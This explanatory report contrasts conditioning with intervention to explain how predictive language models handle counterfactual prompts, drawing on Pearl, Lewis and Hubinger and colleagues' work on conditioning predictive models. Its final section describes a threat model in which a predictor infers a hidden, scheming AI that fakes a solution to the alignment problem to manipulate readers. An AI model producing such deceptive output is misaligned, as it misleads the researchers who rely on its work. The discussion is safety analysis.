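# Prompts as observations rather than interventions in predictive language models

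## Predictors, prompts and interventions

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to each way the text might continue. Developers make one by running a neural network over a very large collection of documents and repeatedly adjusting it to give more probability to the words that actually came next. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the model's reply is a continuation of it. Many prompts ask about a world that differs from the real one in some respect, such as what would have happened if a central bank had raised interest rates or a patient had taken a different drug. Someone who asks such a question usually wants to change one thing and leave everything that came before it the same. But a model that has learned only to predict text treats the prompt as a document that occurred in the world, so its continuation reflects the circumstances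 most likely to have led someone to write that document.

Statisticians distinguish conditioning from intervention. Conditioning means updating all one's beliefs after observing something, while intervention means setting a variable from outside, so that its value carries no information about its usual causes. The two can give very different answers, and the fluency of a reply does not show whether it answers a question about conditioning or one about intervention.

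### What a predictor has to estimate

In this report, a "predictor" is any model trained to give the probability of what comes next in its data. Language models are the main case, though a model of video frames would also qualify. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), a theoretical paper, puts the usual vocabulary of a large model at 30,000 to 100,000 tokens. To write a passage, the model gives each possible next token a probability, draws one token accordingly, adds it to the text and repeats.

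The crudest way to predict the next word is to look at the last few words and see what usually follows them. The same paper gives the example of a scene in a bar, where a model that kept only the last words would lose track of the setting and might continue with a three-course menu. The paper therefore treats each document as generated in two steps. A latent context comes first, and then the tokens follow one by one, with probabilities that depend on that context.

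A latent variable is a fact about the world or the author that the text does not state and the model must infer. For example, if a document opens with "The minister denied yesterday that", the next words depend on the country, the decade, whether the text is from a newspaper or a thriller, and what its author wanted from the reader, none of which the opening establishes. A predictor that ignored these differences would spread its probability over continuations that no single author would write, and it would score badly in training. A good predictor therefore has to behave as though it were estimating the author, date, place and purpose, and refining that estimate as it read more words.

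This has an exact form. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, a report from the AI company DeepMind, note that predicting each item of a sequence by conditioning on the earlier items is optimal on average under the log loss, the standard training penalty, which grows as the model gives less probability to what actually came next. Where latent variables govern the sequence, the procedure amounts to Bayesian prediction. With z for a possible setting of the latent variables:

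P(next token | text) = Σ_z P(z | text) · P(next token | text, z)

The first factor is the probability of that setting given the text so far, and the second is what would come next if the setting were known. The model averages over all the settings.

This describes an ideal predictor. A real network may or may not contain the latent variables in any recognisable form. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) studies this question mathematically by analysing when next-token prediction is enough to recover the concepts behind a text. The discussion below depends little on the answer, and requires only that the model's probabilities roughly match the ideal predictor's.

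### The training data as a camera

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of language models along these lines, and analyzes how people might use very capable predictors safely. It starts from a thought experiment in an earlier report on AI safety, in which a model predicts what a security camera in a vault will show. If a thief takes a diamond from the vault and puts a screen with a picture of it in front of the lens, the predicted frames are the same as if nothing had happened. The model gives its users only camera frames, so they learn only what those frames reveal about the vault.

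Hubinger and colleagues argue that a language model's "camera" is the whole procedure that turned the world into training data, including what people chose to write and put on the internet, how the developers scraped and filtered it, and how they split it into tokens. To predict the camera's output well, a model needs some representation of both the world and the camera. It also has to estimate which hidden states of the world most likely produced its observations, a step Hubinger and colleagues call back inference. On this account, even the date is a hidden state, because the training documents are not in chronological order and the model has to estimate when the data was collected.

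Hubinger and colleagues think that larger models, at least, are unlikely to represent only the writer of a text, because what people write depends too heavily on their surroundings to be predicted without any knowledge of the situation. They expect a model to represent the author's immediate surroundings with high fidelity and more distant things with low fidelity, since additional detail improves next-token accuracy less and less.

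A prompt can give a predictive model a camera frame that shows a diamond in a vault, but it cannot establish that the diamond is there. Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of condition, that a certain text or recording exists, an observation conditional. The limit is easy to overlook because prompts look like statements of fact. Typing "New York Times" above an article shows only that a document bears those words, and the document could be a newspaper article, a parody or a forgery. Developers could label every training document with its web address and date, and prompts could then use the same labels, but the labels would still be part of the observed data and could have been faked.

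Observation conditionals affect what we infer about both the past and the future. In an example from the same work, if we learn that someone will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we conclude that the treasure is there today, even though the digging did not put it there. Causes act only forward in time, but a predictor uses all the evidence it has, including evidence about earlier events from later ones.

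### Seeing and doing

Low atmospheric pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings storms, so a low reading is good reason to expect bad weather. If a child opens a dial barometer and pushes the needle down to the same low reading, the weather does not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) takes the barometer example from a 1969 work by Jeffrey and uses it to show that two things can reliably occur together although neither causes the other.

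Write X for the reading and Y for the weather. The conditional probability P(Y | X) is the probability of both together divided by the probability of X:

P(Y | X) = P(X and Y) / P(X)

The conditional probability, P(Y | X), gives the chance of a storm among the occasions when the barometer reads low in the ordinary way. The interventional probability, P(Y | do(X)), gives the chance of a storm when someone has forced the reading low. The notation comes from Judea Pearl, who recalls on his blog, *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice*, that he first wrote the operator as Set(X = x) in 1993 and that it later became do(X = x).

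A small graph shows the difference between observing and intervening. Let Z be the atmospheric pressure, X the needle's position and Y the weather. One arrow runs from Z to X, because pressure moves the needle, and another runs from Z to Y, because pressure makes the weather. No arrow joins X and Y. Observing X gives information about Z, and therefore about Y. Intervening on X removes the arrow from Z to X and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. Once the child has set the needle, its position gives no information about the pressure, and the forecast returns to what it was before anyone looked at the needle. Z is a confounder, a common cause of the condition (X) and the outcome (Y) that makes conditioning and intervening give different answers.

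In general X may affect Y as well, so that there is a third arrow, from X to Y. The two quantities are then:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(Y | x, z)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ_z P(z) · P(Y | x, z)

The formulas differ in one term. Conditioning weights each possible state of the confounder Z by its probability given the observed value of X, while intervening weights it by its probability before X is observed. The two agree when Z is already known, because X then adds no information about it. They disagree most when X reveals Z completely. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives an example of this extreme, in which Z is 1 with probability p, and X and Y both copy it. Seeing X = 1 makes Y = 1 certain, but forcing X to 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at p.

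People handle the distinction rather well. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) report four experiments in which participants learned about a causal system only by observation, then predicted what would follow from an event they either saw or brought about. In one system, a substance in an animal's blood raises the levels of two others, and this first substance is high in half the animals. If one of the two dependent substances is found to be high, the other must be high too, but if it is high because it was injected, the chance that the other is high remains one half. Participants gave different predictions for the two situations, although they had never seen an injection.

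Observational data can be enough to answer an interventional question if the direction of the causal arrows is also known. Ortega and colleagues stress this condition because reversing one arrow changes the answer, even when the correlations stay the same. A language model that learns only from observation could therefore still give an interventional answer, depending on which calculation the prompt triggers.

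### What the user does and what the model computes

A user who types a prompt intervenes on the text, because the words come from the user instead of, say, a reporter or a ship's officer. But developers trained the model on text produced without such interventions, so its probabilities describe how documents continue when their openings arise from their usual causes. Given an opening x, the model approximates P(continuation | opening = x). It therefore infers the same things about the origin of a prompt as it would about the same words in the training data.

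*A Tale of Two Structures* (Alabdulmohsin and Steiner, 2025) applies the graph above to text. A latent context produces the beginning of a text, and the context and the beginning together produce the rest. Under that causal model, the paper argues, prompting corresponds to a do-query, whereas a language model has learned the conditional distribution. Its formulas for the two are those given above, with the context in place of Z, and it illustrates the difference with a toy world where all conversation is about either the weather or fairy tales. The paper presents the causal model as a hypothesis, and its experiments on the statistical properties of machine-written articles do not isolate the model's effect. Under this hypothesis, richer prompts should have narrowed the gap between machine and human text, but they did so only unevenly. On one measure, an unordered list of keywords worked better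 than a summary. The claim about prompting is supported more by what the training objective rewards than by these experiments.

Suppose, for example, that the prompt is an entry from a ship's log with a very low barometer reading, and the model has to write the next entry. A good predictor will write about wind and shortened sail, even if the user had in mind a ship on which someone had pushed the needle down. Nothing in the entry indicates this, and tampering rarely causes such readings in real logs.

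A user cannot perform Pearl's do-operation by writing a prompt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) calls his notation misleading because do(X = x) is not an event in the original probability space. For a language model, the events in that space are documents. The closest a user can come is to write that somebody intervened to set X to x, but that sentence is another observation, and it is evidence about who would write it and why.

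Hubinger and colleagues want the model to treat prompts as ordinary documents. Ideally, they want it to learn a camera that points at the collection of training data and never at whatever procedure generates its inputs later. Users could then put a false date or web address on a prompt, and the model would take it at face value. The same property causes the trouble described here, because such a model will also take a false premise at face value, along with everything the premise would imply if an ordinary author had written it.

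"Intervention" has a second use in this field. Researchers often change one detail of a prompt, such as a patient's gender, and measure how the output changes. This is an intervention on the model's input, and it shows how the model responds. It does not by itself show whether the model treated the new detail as something imposed on the patient or as a clue about the patient. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that every such edit also changes the wording, so the measured effect combines the effects of the variable and the wording.

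*Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes language models' weakness on counterfactual questions to their training on observational, factual data, which lets them approximate only the factual part of the range of possible outcomes. This is probably too strong as a general claim, because training data include repair manuals and reports of clinical trials, from which a predictor can learn what tends to happen when people intervene. But it learns this as part of the content of documents, and a prompt that merely asserts the changed fact does not lead it to use this knowledge.

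All of this fits base models best, which are trained only to predict text. Most people now use post-trained models, which are trained further to follow instructions, often using human ratings of their answers. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible that many such models were still well described as predictors, but they were unsure whether this was the best description of models trained on human ratings, and they listed the question among their open problems. It is an empirical question whether a given instruction-following model has learned to handle "suppose that" much as a person would, or has kept the predictor's habit and only sounds more obliging.

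## Four things a counterfactual question can mean

A user might ask, "Suppose the world's chip factories had halted last spring. Would research institutes be publishing at their normal rate a year later?" The user may want to know what to expect given a news report that the factories halted. They may want to know what to expect if the factories really did halt, for any of the usual reasons. They may want to know what would follow if somebody shut the factories down from outside, regardless of the state of the economy. Or they may know that the factories ran all year and that the economy was calm, and want to know what would have happened if the factories had halted under those same conditions.

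The same English sentence can express all four questions, and naming the event does not distinguish them. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* contains a machine-checked proof that an intervention and an observation refer to the same event, "X has the value x", and differ only in the mechanism that produces the value. So the user has to specify how the halt came about and which other facts stay the same before anyone can judge a model's answer.

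### A report, an event and an intervention

The answers can differ widely, as in this example with illustrative numbers. Let C be a severe economic crisis, H the halt of the chip factories, and Y research institutes publishing at their normal rate a year later.

| | Crisis | No crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this state of the economy | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| Probability of a halt, H | 0.5 | 0.001 |
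| Probability of normal publishing, Y, after a halt | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Probability of normal publishing, Y, without a halt | 0.4 | 0.95 |

A news report of a halt, R, appears with probability 0.9 if a halt occurred and 0.002 if none did. The report has no effect on research. The crisis is a confounder because it both closes factories and cuts research budgets.

The event conditional supposes that the factories really halted and leaves the cause open. A halt can come about with a crisis or without one:

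P(H) = 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.01098

Crises contribute 0.01 of that total, so P(C | H) = 0.01 / 0.01098 = 0.91. A crisis that had a 2% chance before anyone knew of the halt has a 91% chance afterwards. The forecast for research averages over the two states of the economy with these new weights:

P(Y | H) = Σ_c P(c | H) · P(Y | H, c) = 0.91 × 0.3 + 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.35

The observation conditional supposes only that the report exists. The reader of a report has to allow for the chance that it is false:

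P(H | R) = (0.9 × 0.01098) / (0.9 × 0.01098 + 0.002 × 0.98902) = 0.83

P(Y | R) = Σ_h P(h | R) · P(Y | h) = 0.83 × 0.35 + 0.17 × 0.94 = 0.45

Here 0.94 is the probability that the institutes publish normally if the factories have kept running. Normal publishing is more likely given a report of a halt than given an actual halt, because about one such report in six is wrong.

Since a prompt can state only a report, a user who wants the event conditional has to supply better evidence. Adding a second report whose errors are independent of the first's raises the probability of the halt above 0.999 and lowers the forecast for research from 0.45 to 0.35. But for a user who wants to know the effect of a shutdown imposed from outside, the new forecast is further from the answer, because stronger evidence for the halt is also stronger evidence for the crisis.

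The interventional conditional supposes that somebody brought the halt about from outside, so each state of the economy keeps its prior weight:

P(Y | do(H)) = Σ_c P(c) · P(Y | H, c) = 0.02 × 0.3 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.89

This averaging over the confounder with its prior probabilities is called adjustment. The same calculation for factories that somebody keeps running gives 0.94, so the halt itself lowers the institutes' chance of a normal year by 0.05. Comparing the two event conditionals, 0.94 without a halt and 0.35 with one, would give a drop of 0.59, nearly twelve times too large, because almost all of that drop is caused by the crisis.

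### Keeping what the user knows

The interventional conditional describes a typical year in which somebody shuts the factories. A person looking back on a particular year usually knows more about it, and can ask what would have happened in that year had somebody shut the factories, with everything else about it as it was. Philosophers and statisticians call this a counterfactual, and von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers call this version an interventional counterfactual.

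Write u for a full setting of the background facts, meaning everything that the causal model takes as given, such as whether a crisis struck and how lucky each institute was. Write e for what the user knows about the actual year. Then:

P(Y_H | e) = Σ_u P(u | e) · Y_H(u)

Y_H(u) is 1 if the institutes would publish normally under background facts u after somebody imposed the halt, and 0 otherwise. Pearl computes it in three steps called abduction, action and prediction.

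1. Infer the background facts from what actually happened, replacing P(u) with P(u | e).
2. Change the event, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving every other causal law in place.
3. Predict the outcome by running the changed model forward from the inferred background facts.

If the user knows that there was no crisis and no halt, the first step sets the probability of a crisis to zero, the second imposes the halt anyway, and the third gives 0.90. If the user knows only that the factories ran, the probability of a crisis falls from 2% to 1%, because a crisis would quite likely have closed them, and the answer is 0.894. Both answers are close to 0.888, but the difference can be much larger. If the user had lived through a crisis in which the factories kept running, the same steps would give 0.30.

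Conditioning alone cannot express this question, because the user knows that the factories did not halt but supposes that they did, and no probability is defined given both. The three steps avoid the contradiction by using what actually happened only to learn about the background, then discarding that fact.

Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, work through a small example in which all of these answers come apart. Rewritten with plainer letters, it has three quantities:

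p = u₁, q = p + u₂, s = p + q + u₃

Each u is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose we observe p = 1, q = 2 and s = 2, and ask what p and s would have been if q had been 3. The observations imply that u₁ = 1, u₂ = 1 and u₃ = −1. Imposing q = 3 leaves p at 1 and gives s = 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Someone who observed only that q = 3 would expect p to be 1.5 and s to be 4.5, because a high q is evidence of a high p. Someone who imposed q = 3 without observing anything would expect p to be 0 and s to be 3. This value of s matches the counterfactual one only because u₁ and u₃ happen to cancel.

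The equations in that example are exact. Probabilities like those in the table above contain less information, sometimes too little to answer a counterfactual question. An introductory post on the forum LessWrong, *What is a counterfactual*, illustrates this with games of chance. To say what would have happened after a different move, we have to know whether the changed game would use the same die roll or a fresh one. The table leaves a similar gap in the chip example. Suppose the user knows that there was no crisis and no halt, and that the institutes published normally. In calm conditions they publish normally in 95% of possible circumstances without a halt and in 90% with one, but the table allows these two sets of circumstances to overlap by anything from 85% to 90%. The probability that the institutes would still have published normally under a halt is therefore between 0.89 and 0.95.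 If they had instead fallen short in that calm year, the table would allow any probability from 0 to 1, because the cause of the shortfall might have been one that a halt would have made worse or one that a halt would have removed. Only knowledge of the mechanism can settle the question, and von Kügelgen and colleagues note that such knowledge is hard to obtain in practice.

Many questions that look counterfactual do not need the first step. If a question states every relevant background fact, there is nothing to infer, and the counterfactual reduces to an ordinary intervention. Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Executable Counterfactuals* that much earlier testing of language models mistakenly relied on such questions. They therefore wrote short programs with a hidden random value. One draws a whole number r between 2 and 8. For an input x of 15 or less, it returns r − x. For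 a larger x, it returns x + r if r is below 5 and r × x otherwise. Suppose a run with x = 10 returned −4. Then r was 6, and the same run with x = 20 would have returned 120. Someone who ignored the recorded run and asked only what x = 20 produces would have to average over the seven possible values of r, which gives about 84.

Vashishtha and colleagues asked each question in two versions, one that disclosed r and one that left the model to infer it. Accuracy was 25–40% lower on the second version, even for strong 2025 models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. Judging by the models' reasoning, the errors came mainly from the inference step. Newer models have appeared since, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model that does well on fully specified questions will also do well when it has to infer a hidden value.

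A network can learn the three steps if they help it predict its training data. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on sequences of number pairs that followed y = βx + u. Each sequence ended with a reference to one earlier pair and a different x, and the model had to predict what y would have been. The right answer is the old y plus β times the change in x, so the model has to recover that pair's noise u and reuse it. The transformers learned to do this, while versions without the attention layers that copy information between positions never did better than guessing the average. The training data contained the correct counterfactual outcome every time, which real-world records do not, because nobody observes the same year both with a halt and without one.

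### Why counterfactuals usually hold the past fixed

The three steps leave the economy as it was when they impose the halt. The philosopher David Lewis gave the classic defence of this choice in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979). He starts from an asymmetry in how we talk. We can often say how the future would be different if the present were different, but we can seldom say anything clearly true about how the past would have been different. Someone who says "if I were free today, I would avenge the wrong he did me last year" takes for granted that the wrong would still have happened.

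There are exceptions, and Lewis takes one from an earlier paper by Downing. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is proud and would never ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him. Lewis calls this a back-tracking argument, and thinks it persuades us only while we attend to it. He explains this by saying that counterfactuals are vague and that context decides how we make them precise. The standard way is to keep the past as it was and suppose that Jim somehow overcame his pride. Other contexts favour a reading in which the past is different, and speakers then tend to say "would have to have been" instead of "would have been".

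Lewis wanted to derive the standard reading from a general theory rather than stipulate that the past stays fixed. In that theory, a counterfactual is true if some possible world where both its supposition and its conclusion hold is closer to ours than any world where the supposition holds but the conclusion fails. The difficulty is defining "closer". Kit Fine had objected that the theory gave the wrong result for "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust", because a world in which Nixon pressed the button and a wire then failed looks much more like ours than a world in ruins.

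In reply Lewis compared several worlds, assuming for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic. In one, history matches ours exactly until just before the decision, when a tiny miracle, perhaps a few extra neurons firing in Nixon's brain, leads him to press the button, and the missiles fly. In another, no law ever breaks, but then the whole past must differ from ours, however far back we go. In a third, a second small miracle stops the signal, but Nixon's fingerprints, his memories and the click on the tape remain, so the match with our world is only approximate. In a fourth, an enormous miracle wipes out every one of those traces. Lewis concluded that the first world has to count as the closest, which means that the standard reading follows these priorities, in descending order:

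1. Avoid large and widespread violations of law.
2. Match the actual facts exactly over as much of space and time as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate resemblance, even in matters we care about.

None of these rules refers to the direction of time. On this account, the past stays fixed because one small miracle is enough to make a world diverge from ours, while making it match ours again would take a great many. Every event leaves widespread traces, and all of them would have to be erased.

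Conditioning on the halt allows no miracle, as in the lawful world where Nixon presses the button, so the past must be one in which the factories would have closed on their own. Lewis rejects such worlds partly because they would make counterfactuals useless, since we know far too little to work out what the past would have been. He credits this point to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. The objection is weaker against a predictor, which can assign probabilities to the possible pasts, as it did above when it gave 91% for a crisis. The stronger reason not to use that answer is that a person thinking about a shutdown did not ask about a crisis.

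Pearl's second step plays the same role as Lewis's small miracle, though Pearl preferred to describe it as minor surgery on the equations. It is simpler than Lewis's version, which allows a short transition period before the supposed event, because a match a foot from the matchbox cannot strike it without first travelling that foot. Lewis thought there might be many ways for the transition to go and no fact about which would have occurred. The same is true of the factories. A strike, a government order and a poisoned gas supply would each halt them from outside, and each would have further effects of its own, so even under the interventional reading the user has to specify what halts them.

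### Revising the past

Bennett (1984) later argued, in *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, that conditionals about the past are more ordinary than Lewis's account allows. The paper compares two sentences about Adlai Stevenson, who lost the American presidential election of 1952. The first runs forward in time: if Stevenson had been President in 1953, the Vietnam war would not have escalated in the 1960s. The second runs backward: if he had been President in 1953, he would have won the election in 1952. The second sounds at least as natural as the first, and Bennett's analysis allows for both together. "If the factories had halted, there would have been a crisis" also runs backward.

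Von Kügelgen and colleagues note that in a deterministic world, if an event had gone differently, then either the laws of nature were violated at some point or the starting conditions were different. Lewis and Pearl allow a local violation of the laws and keep the starting conditions fixed, while a backtracking counterfactual keeps the laws and changes the starting conditions as little as possible. Their appendix applies both approaches to an example of Pearl's, in which a court orders an execution, a captain signals, two riflemen fire and the prisoner dies. The question is what would have happened if the first rifleman had not fired. On the interventional reading, he disobeyed or his rifle jammed, the second rifleman still fired, and the prisoner still dies. On the backtracking reading, the first rifleman held fire because the court gave no order, so the prisoner lives.

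Backtracking often gives no single answer, because several changes to the background can produce the same event. In the example with p, q and s, q could have been 3 because u₂ was 2, because u₁ was 2, or because both were 1.5, and s is then 3, 4 or 3.5. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore add a probability P_B(u* | u) for each alternative background u* given the actual background u. The modeller must choose these probabilities, and usually gives higher ones to backgrounds closer to the actual one. In *Transporting the Past*, Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026) handle the common case in which the evidence leaves the actual background uncertain. They shift the whole distribution over possible backgrounds by the smallest distance that makes the supposed event occur, and they say that preferring the smallest shift is a modelling choice.

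At one extreme, the modeller can ignore what actually happened and set P_B(u* | u) to the prior probability P(u*). The backtracking answer is then the event conditional P(Y | H), so backtracking is a fair description of what a predictor does with a supposition in a prompt.

In the chip example, keeping more of the actual world's background facts fixed hardly brings the answer closer to the interventional one. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a scheme by the psychologists Lucas and Kemp in which each background fact keeps its actual value with some probability and otherwise takes a new one at random. Starting from a year with no crisis and no halt, the answer is 0.35 whether facts persist half the time or 99% of the time. Something has to change for the factories to close, and a crisis followed by a closure is about ten times as likely as a closure in calm conditions, however likely facts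 are to persist.

Holding the right fact fixed does change the answer. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that one can move gradually from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by fixing more of the variables that come before the supposed event. If the absence of a crisis is held fixed, something else must have caused the halt, and the answer is 0.90 on either reading. Fixing this one fact is enough because the crisis is the only confounder in the example. With several confounders, the user would have to know and fix them all.

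Backtracking depends only on how the variables respond to the background, which a predictor could in principle learn without knowing which variable causes which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show that a model in which X causes Y, one in which Y causes X and one in which both share a cause can all give the same backtracking answers. Backtracking therefore requires less causal knowledge, but it can't be used to find out what an action would do. It also gives no answer if no background would have produced the supposed event under the existing laws.

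The two readings can be combined. In an appendix, von Kügelgen and colleagues add a variable to the causal model that records whether an event arose in the ordinary way or whether something outside the system set it. A factory halt is normally evidence of a crisis, but a halt imposed from outside is not, provided such interference is unrelated to crises. Ordinary conditioning on the added variable then gives the interventional answer, 0.89. So a model that can only condition can in principle answer interventional questions, as long as it represents the possibility of outside interference and the user can get it to treat that interference as having occurred.

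### Which reading to want

Readers can usually identify the right reading by deciding whether the supposed event should count as evidence about its causes. If it should not, they also need to decide whether to keep particular facts about the actual world or average over typical cases.

| Reading | Formula | Chip example | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report of the halt exists | P(Y \| R) | 0.45 | judging an unconfirmed report |
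| The halt happened | P(Y \| H) | 0.35 | forecasting after confirmed news |
| Somebody brought the halt about | P(Y \| do(H)) | 0.89 | deciding whether to act |
| Somebody brought it about, and the known facts stay | P(Y_H \| e) | 0.90 with no crisis | judging a past decision or event |

The interventional readings in the table are not always better. A foundation that has just learned of a worldwide halt and has to plan next year's grants needs 0.35. If it used 0.89, it would be ignoring the most important thing it can infer from the halt, that the economy is probably in trouble.

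A government deciding whether to order a halt should use the figure of 0.89 if it would give the order regardless of economic conditions. If it would give the order only in a crisis, it should use the figure for a crisis, 0.30, because any halt it orders will then coincide with a crisis. A government that already knows the state of the economy should use the figure for that state.

The last row of the table applies to judgements about the past. Investigators who ask whether a shutdown would have harmed research if one had occurred last year are asking about last year's economy, so anything they know about that year belongs in abduction, the first of Pearl's three steps.

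Backtracking has its own uses. Liu and colleagues describe a factory where one stop signal halted two production lines. Had line A continued, would line B have continued too? An engineer considering overriding the signal on line A should answer no, since the signal would still stop line B. An investigator who asks how line A could have continued without any tampering should answer yes, because there would have been no signal. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make a similar distinction for people whom an automated system has refused a loan. An applicant who asks what to change to get the loan needs an interventional answer, since a higher income will also affect their savings. But an applicant who wants to understand or contest the decision may be better served by backtracking. They also quote the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that backtracking matters in diagnosis and that the two kinds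 of counterfactual have different truth conditions. And they cite the philosopher Julian Reiss, who argues that historians' counterfactuals are backtracking ones, since historians want to know what could plausibly have led to the alternative event.

People switch between these readings without saying so. In experiments by Gerstenberg and others, cited by von Kügelgen and colleagues, people were more likely to revise the past when the question asked about a supposed event's causes, while most held the past fixed when it asked directly about the event's effects. The question's wording and context also changed how people thought the event had come about. A language model has only the wording and whatever context the user types.

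When that context includes the causal structure, models can do well. *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave models verbal descriptions of the diagrams philosophers use to show which events trigger or prevent others, and asked what would have happened had one event been different. The models answered 20 of 25 questions correctly, and in the correct answers they left everything before the changed event unchanged. But those descriptions left little for a model to infer. Most prompts leave out much more, and in those the supposed event can change what the model infers about everything unstated.

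*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) analyses the common practice of using a language model to simulate an experiment on people. Researchers describe a simulated person by a few attributes, such as age and occupation, assign a treatment and compare the outcomes. The comparison is valid only if the attributes they left out have the same distribution with and without the treatment. Random assignment ensures this in a real experiment, but in a simulation, mentioning the treatment can change what sort of person the model infers. The researchers want P(Y | do(H)), but a prompt that states the treatment as one more fact about the person gives them something closer to P(Y | H).

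## What a predictor infers from a counterfactual prompt

A predictor's back inference from a prompt follows a simple rule. For a possible origin o and a text x:

P(o | x) ∝ P(o) · P(x | o)

A possible origin for a prompt is more probable if it is common and would readily produce the prompt's words. When a prompt asserts an event that never happened, the inference can go wrong for the user in four ways. The model may infer the event's usual causes, infer a strange cause because the event is so improbable, interpret the text as a joke or an error, or interpret it as a prompt or a test.

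### The event's usual causes

Hubinger and colleagues give an example about Evan Hubinger, who grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area. Suppose a model is told that he has moved away. If it has little information about him, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but if it has a lot, it might infer that an earthquake has struck.

The well-informed model infers an earthquake because it had already accounted for all his known reasons to stay or leave, and had predicted that he would stay. If he left anyway, the cause was probably something the model could not have predicted, and even a very advanced model is unlikely to predict an earthquake. For illustration, suppose an earthquake drives him out of the region with probability 1 in 2,000 in any year. A model with little information about him assigns a probability of 1 in 50 to a move home to his family. If he leaves and these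 are the only two possible explanations, that model gives the family explanation a probability of 98%. A model with the information that he has no family home elsewhere assigns such a move a probability of 1 in 50,000, which makes the earthquake 96% likely.

Suppose the user wanted to know how Hubinger's research would go if he worked in another city. The poorly informed model writes about somebody who has moved to be near his parents. The well-informed model writes about somebody who, like his colleagues, has lost his office in an earthquake. Either could be a good forecast after a real move, but neither isolates the effect of moving. A better model doesn't remove the problem and may make it harder to anticipate, because most users could guess that a model might assume a family reason, but few would think of an earthquake.

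Users can detect this kind of inference by asking about things the supposed event could not have changed, such as what happened in the months before it. If Hubinger's neighbours have also moved out in the continuation, the model has probably assumed a disaster. A model that inferred an economic crisis from a halt of the chip factories might describe budget cuts that began before the halt. Users have to draw several continuations to see which background is most probable under the model, because it assigns probability to many possible causes and a single continuation usually settles on one.

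In the same way, a model can infer what kind of person usually writes a given text. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a case that arose from training instead of a prompt. Researchers trained a model to answer with nineteenth-century names for birds, such as "Brown Titlark" for the American pipit. The model then behaved like a nineteenth-century person on other topics too, for example by answering that a woman's proper place is in the home. A natural explanation is that most people who wrote "Brown Titlark" lived in that century, and the model inferred the author's other traits from the name. Hubinger and colleagues count further training of this kind as another way to condition a predictor, so the case fits their account but does not prove it.

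### Improbable events and hidden actors

If an event rarely happens in the ordinary way, other explanations for it become more probable, including strange ones. Hubinger and colleagues consider how a predictor should explain an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the most likely explanation was that two exceptional people had played it, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer.

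They worry about a similar shift when users ask for research that people are unlikely to produce. Their main example is a prompt that makes it appear that somebody has fully solved the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. The ordinary explanation is that human researchers solved it. Another is that a powerful AI system with its own aims already exists and wrote the "solution" to manipulate its readers. The second explanation seems unlikely, but a sudden solution by human researchers is also very improbable, so the model's prediction depends on which is more likely.

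Suppose the ordinary route has a probability of 1 in a million. Suppose also that the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a hidden actor, A, who could fake the observation, x, and would certainly do so. Then:

P(A | x) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.000001) = 0.99

The hidden actor was very unlikely before the prompt and is 99% likely after it, because the prompt has ruled out nearly every other explanation. Hubinger and colleagues' general rule is that if the observation in a prompt is less probable than the existence of such an actor, users should expect the model to predict what the actor would write.

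The result depends heavily on the assumption that the actor would fake this particular observation. Hubinger and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a superintelligent actor who knew what people would put in their prompts could probably arrange the world to match. They note that if the actor is less likely to do so, the danger begins only at correspondingly less probable conditions. The table shows the size of this effect when the actor's prior probability is 1 in 10,000.

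| Probability of the ordinary route | Probability that the actor, if real, fakes this observation | Probability of the actor after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 1% |

The argument is therefore strongest for conditions that a schemer would have reason to fake, such as a solution to a famous problem, and much weaker for arbitrary conditions, such as one man's move to another city.

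Hubinger and colleagues also mention a more reassuring possibility. A model that reads about astonishingly good research might infer a world where the whole field is further along. If the model gave such a world a probability of 1 in 10,000 as well, the hidden actor's share in the first row of the table would fall from 99% to about 50%.

A long scenario can be very improbable even if no single claim in it is strange. Three independent details with a probability of 1 in 100 each have a joint probability of 1 in a million. Adding evidence that the event really happened does not prevent a predictor from inferring that the prompt is fabricated, since someone who can fake one newspaper report can probably fake ten.

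The inference also depends on the model's probabilities, which may differ from the user's. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a model accurate enough about international politics to assign a major nuclear war an extremely low probability. A user who thinks such a war fairly likely could put one in a prompt and unknowingly make the hidden actor the best explanation. For future events, users could first have the model estimate the condition's probability. Hubinger and colleagues expect this to be much harder for imagined present events.

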